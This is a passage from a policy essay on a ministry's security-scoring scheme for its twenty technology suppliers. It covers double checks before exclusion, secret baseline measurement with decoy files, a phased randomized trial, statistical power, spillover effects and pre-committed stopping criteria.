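The ministry excludes a supplier only if it fails both checks. Different testers run the second check with new attacks, because a second panel reading the same documents would probably make many of the same mistakes. Requiring two failures raises the average number of unsafe suppliers that escape exclusion from 0.8 to 1.44. While the second check runs, the ministry switches off the flagged product's riskiest functions. If a supplier narrowly passes, the ministry inspects it more closely for the next year.

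If the scheme succeeds in making suppliers safer, a larger share of its exclusions will be wrong. Suppose only one of the 20 suppliers is still unsafe after a few years. A single check will flag an average of 0.8 unsafe suppliers and 1.9 safe ones, so 70% of exclusions would be wrong. With two independent checks, the figure would still be 23%. The ministry can't know how many suppliers are really unsafe, but it can get a rough idea from the share of flagged suppliers that the second check clears, which should be about 43% if four suppliers are unsafe and about 69% if only one is.

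### Finding out whether it works

The ministry secretly collects baseline measurements for six months before announcing the scheme. It runs its tests on products it already uses and counts confidential files in its own outgoing mail. It also puts decoy files on the machines it rents from each compute provider and records whether anyone opens them. Acea's secret period lasted about two months, and a public body may struggle to keep a secret for much longer. If the ministry finds a dangerous leak during this period, it has to tell the supplier, even though this spoils part of the baseline.

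It then phases the scheme in. Ten suppliers chosen by lot start receiving inspections and private results, and the other ten start a year later. The scores don't count in any tender until every supplier has one, because using them against only half the bidders would be unfair and probably unlawful.

Twenty suppliers are very few for an experiment. With ten in each group, the ministry would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 1.25 standard deviations, roughly six times the fall in pollution in Gujarat. The silent baseline helps, because if suppliers' earlier and later results have a correlation of 0.8, the detectable effect shrinks to about 0.75 standard deviations. More visits would help less, because results from the same supplier tend to be alike. If they were as alike as those within a Danish hospital (a correlation of 0.11), 120 checks on one supplier would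 give only as much information as eight or nine independent ones. Andreyanov and colleagues had 8,974 audits of 73 contractors. The ministry should try to run the trial jointly with other buyers so that it includes more suppliers.

The suppliers still waiting may also hear about the inspections and change what they do. In Chile, some sellers in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one began hiding or freezing their hake, but none further away did. If waiting suppliers fix their flaws early, the scheme will look less effective than it is.

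The leaked files and opened decoys never count towards the score, just as blackouts never counted towards Acea's. The Chilean study shows how much an outside measure can change the result. Inspections alone cut visible sales of fresh hake by about 18 percentage points, but when the researchers included hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

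Before it looks at the baseline figures, the ministry writes down which results would end the scheme and gives the document to the national audit office. It will stop excluding suppliers if second checks clear more than two thirds of those flagged over two years. It will scrap the score if the average rises by ten points or more while leaks and opened decoys stay level. With so few suppliers, the result may well be unclear, so the ministry also commits in advance to running the scheme for one more year in that case. If the result is still unclear, it will drop the cut-off but keep the inspections, which can find flaws worth fixing even if the score is useless.
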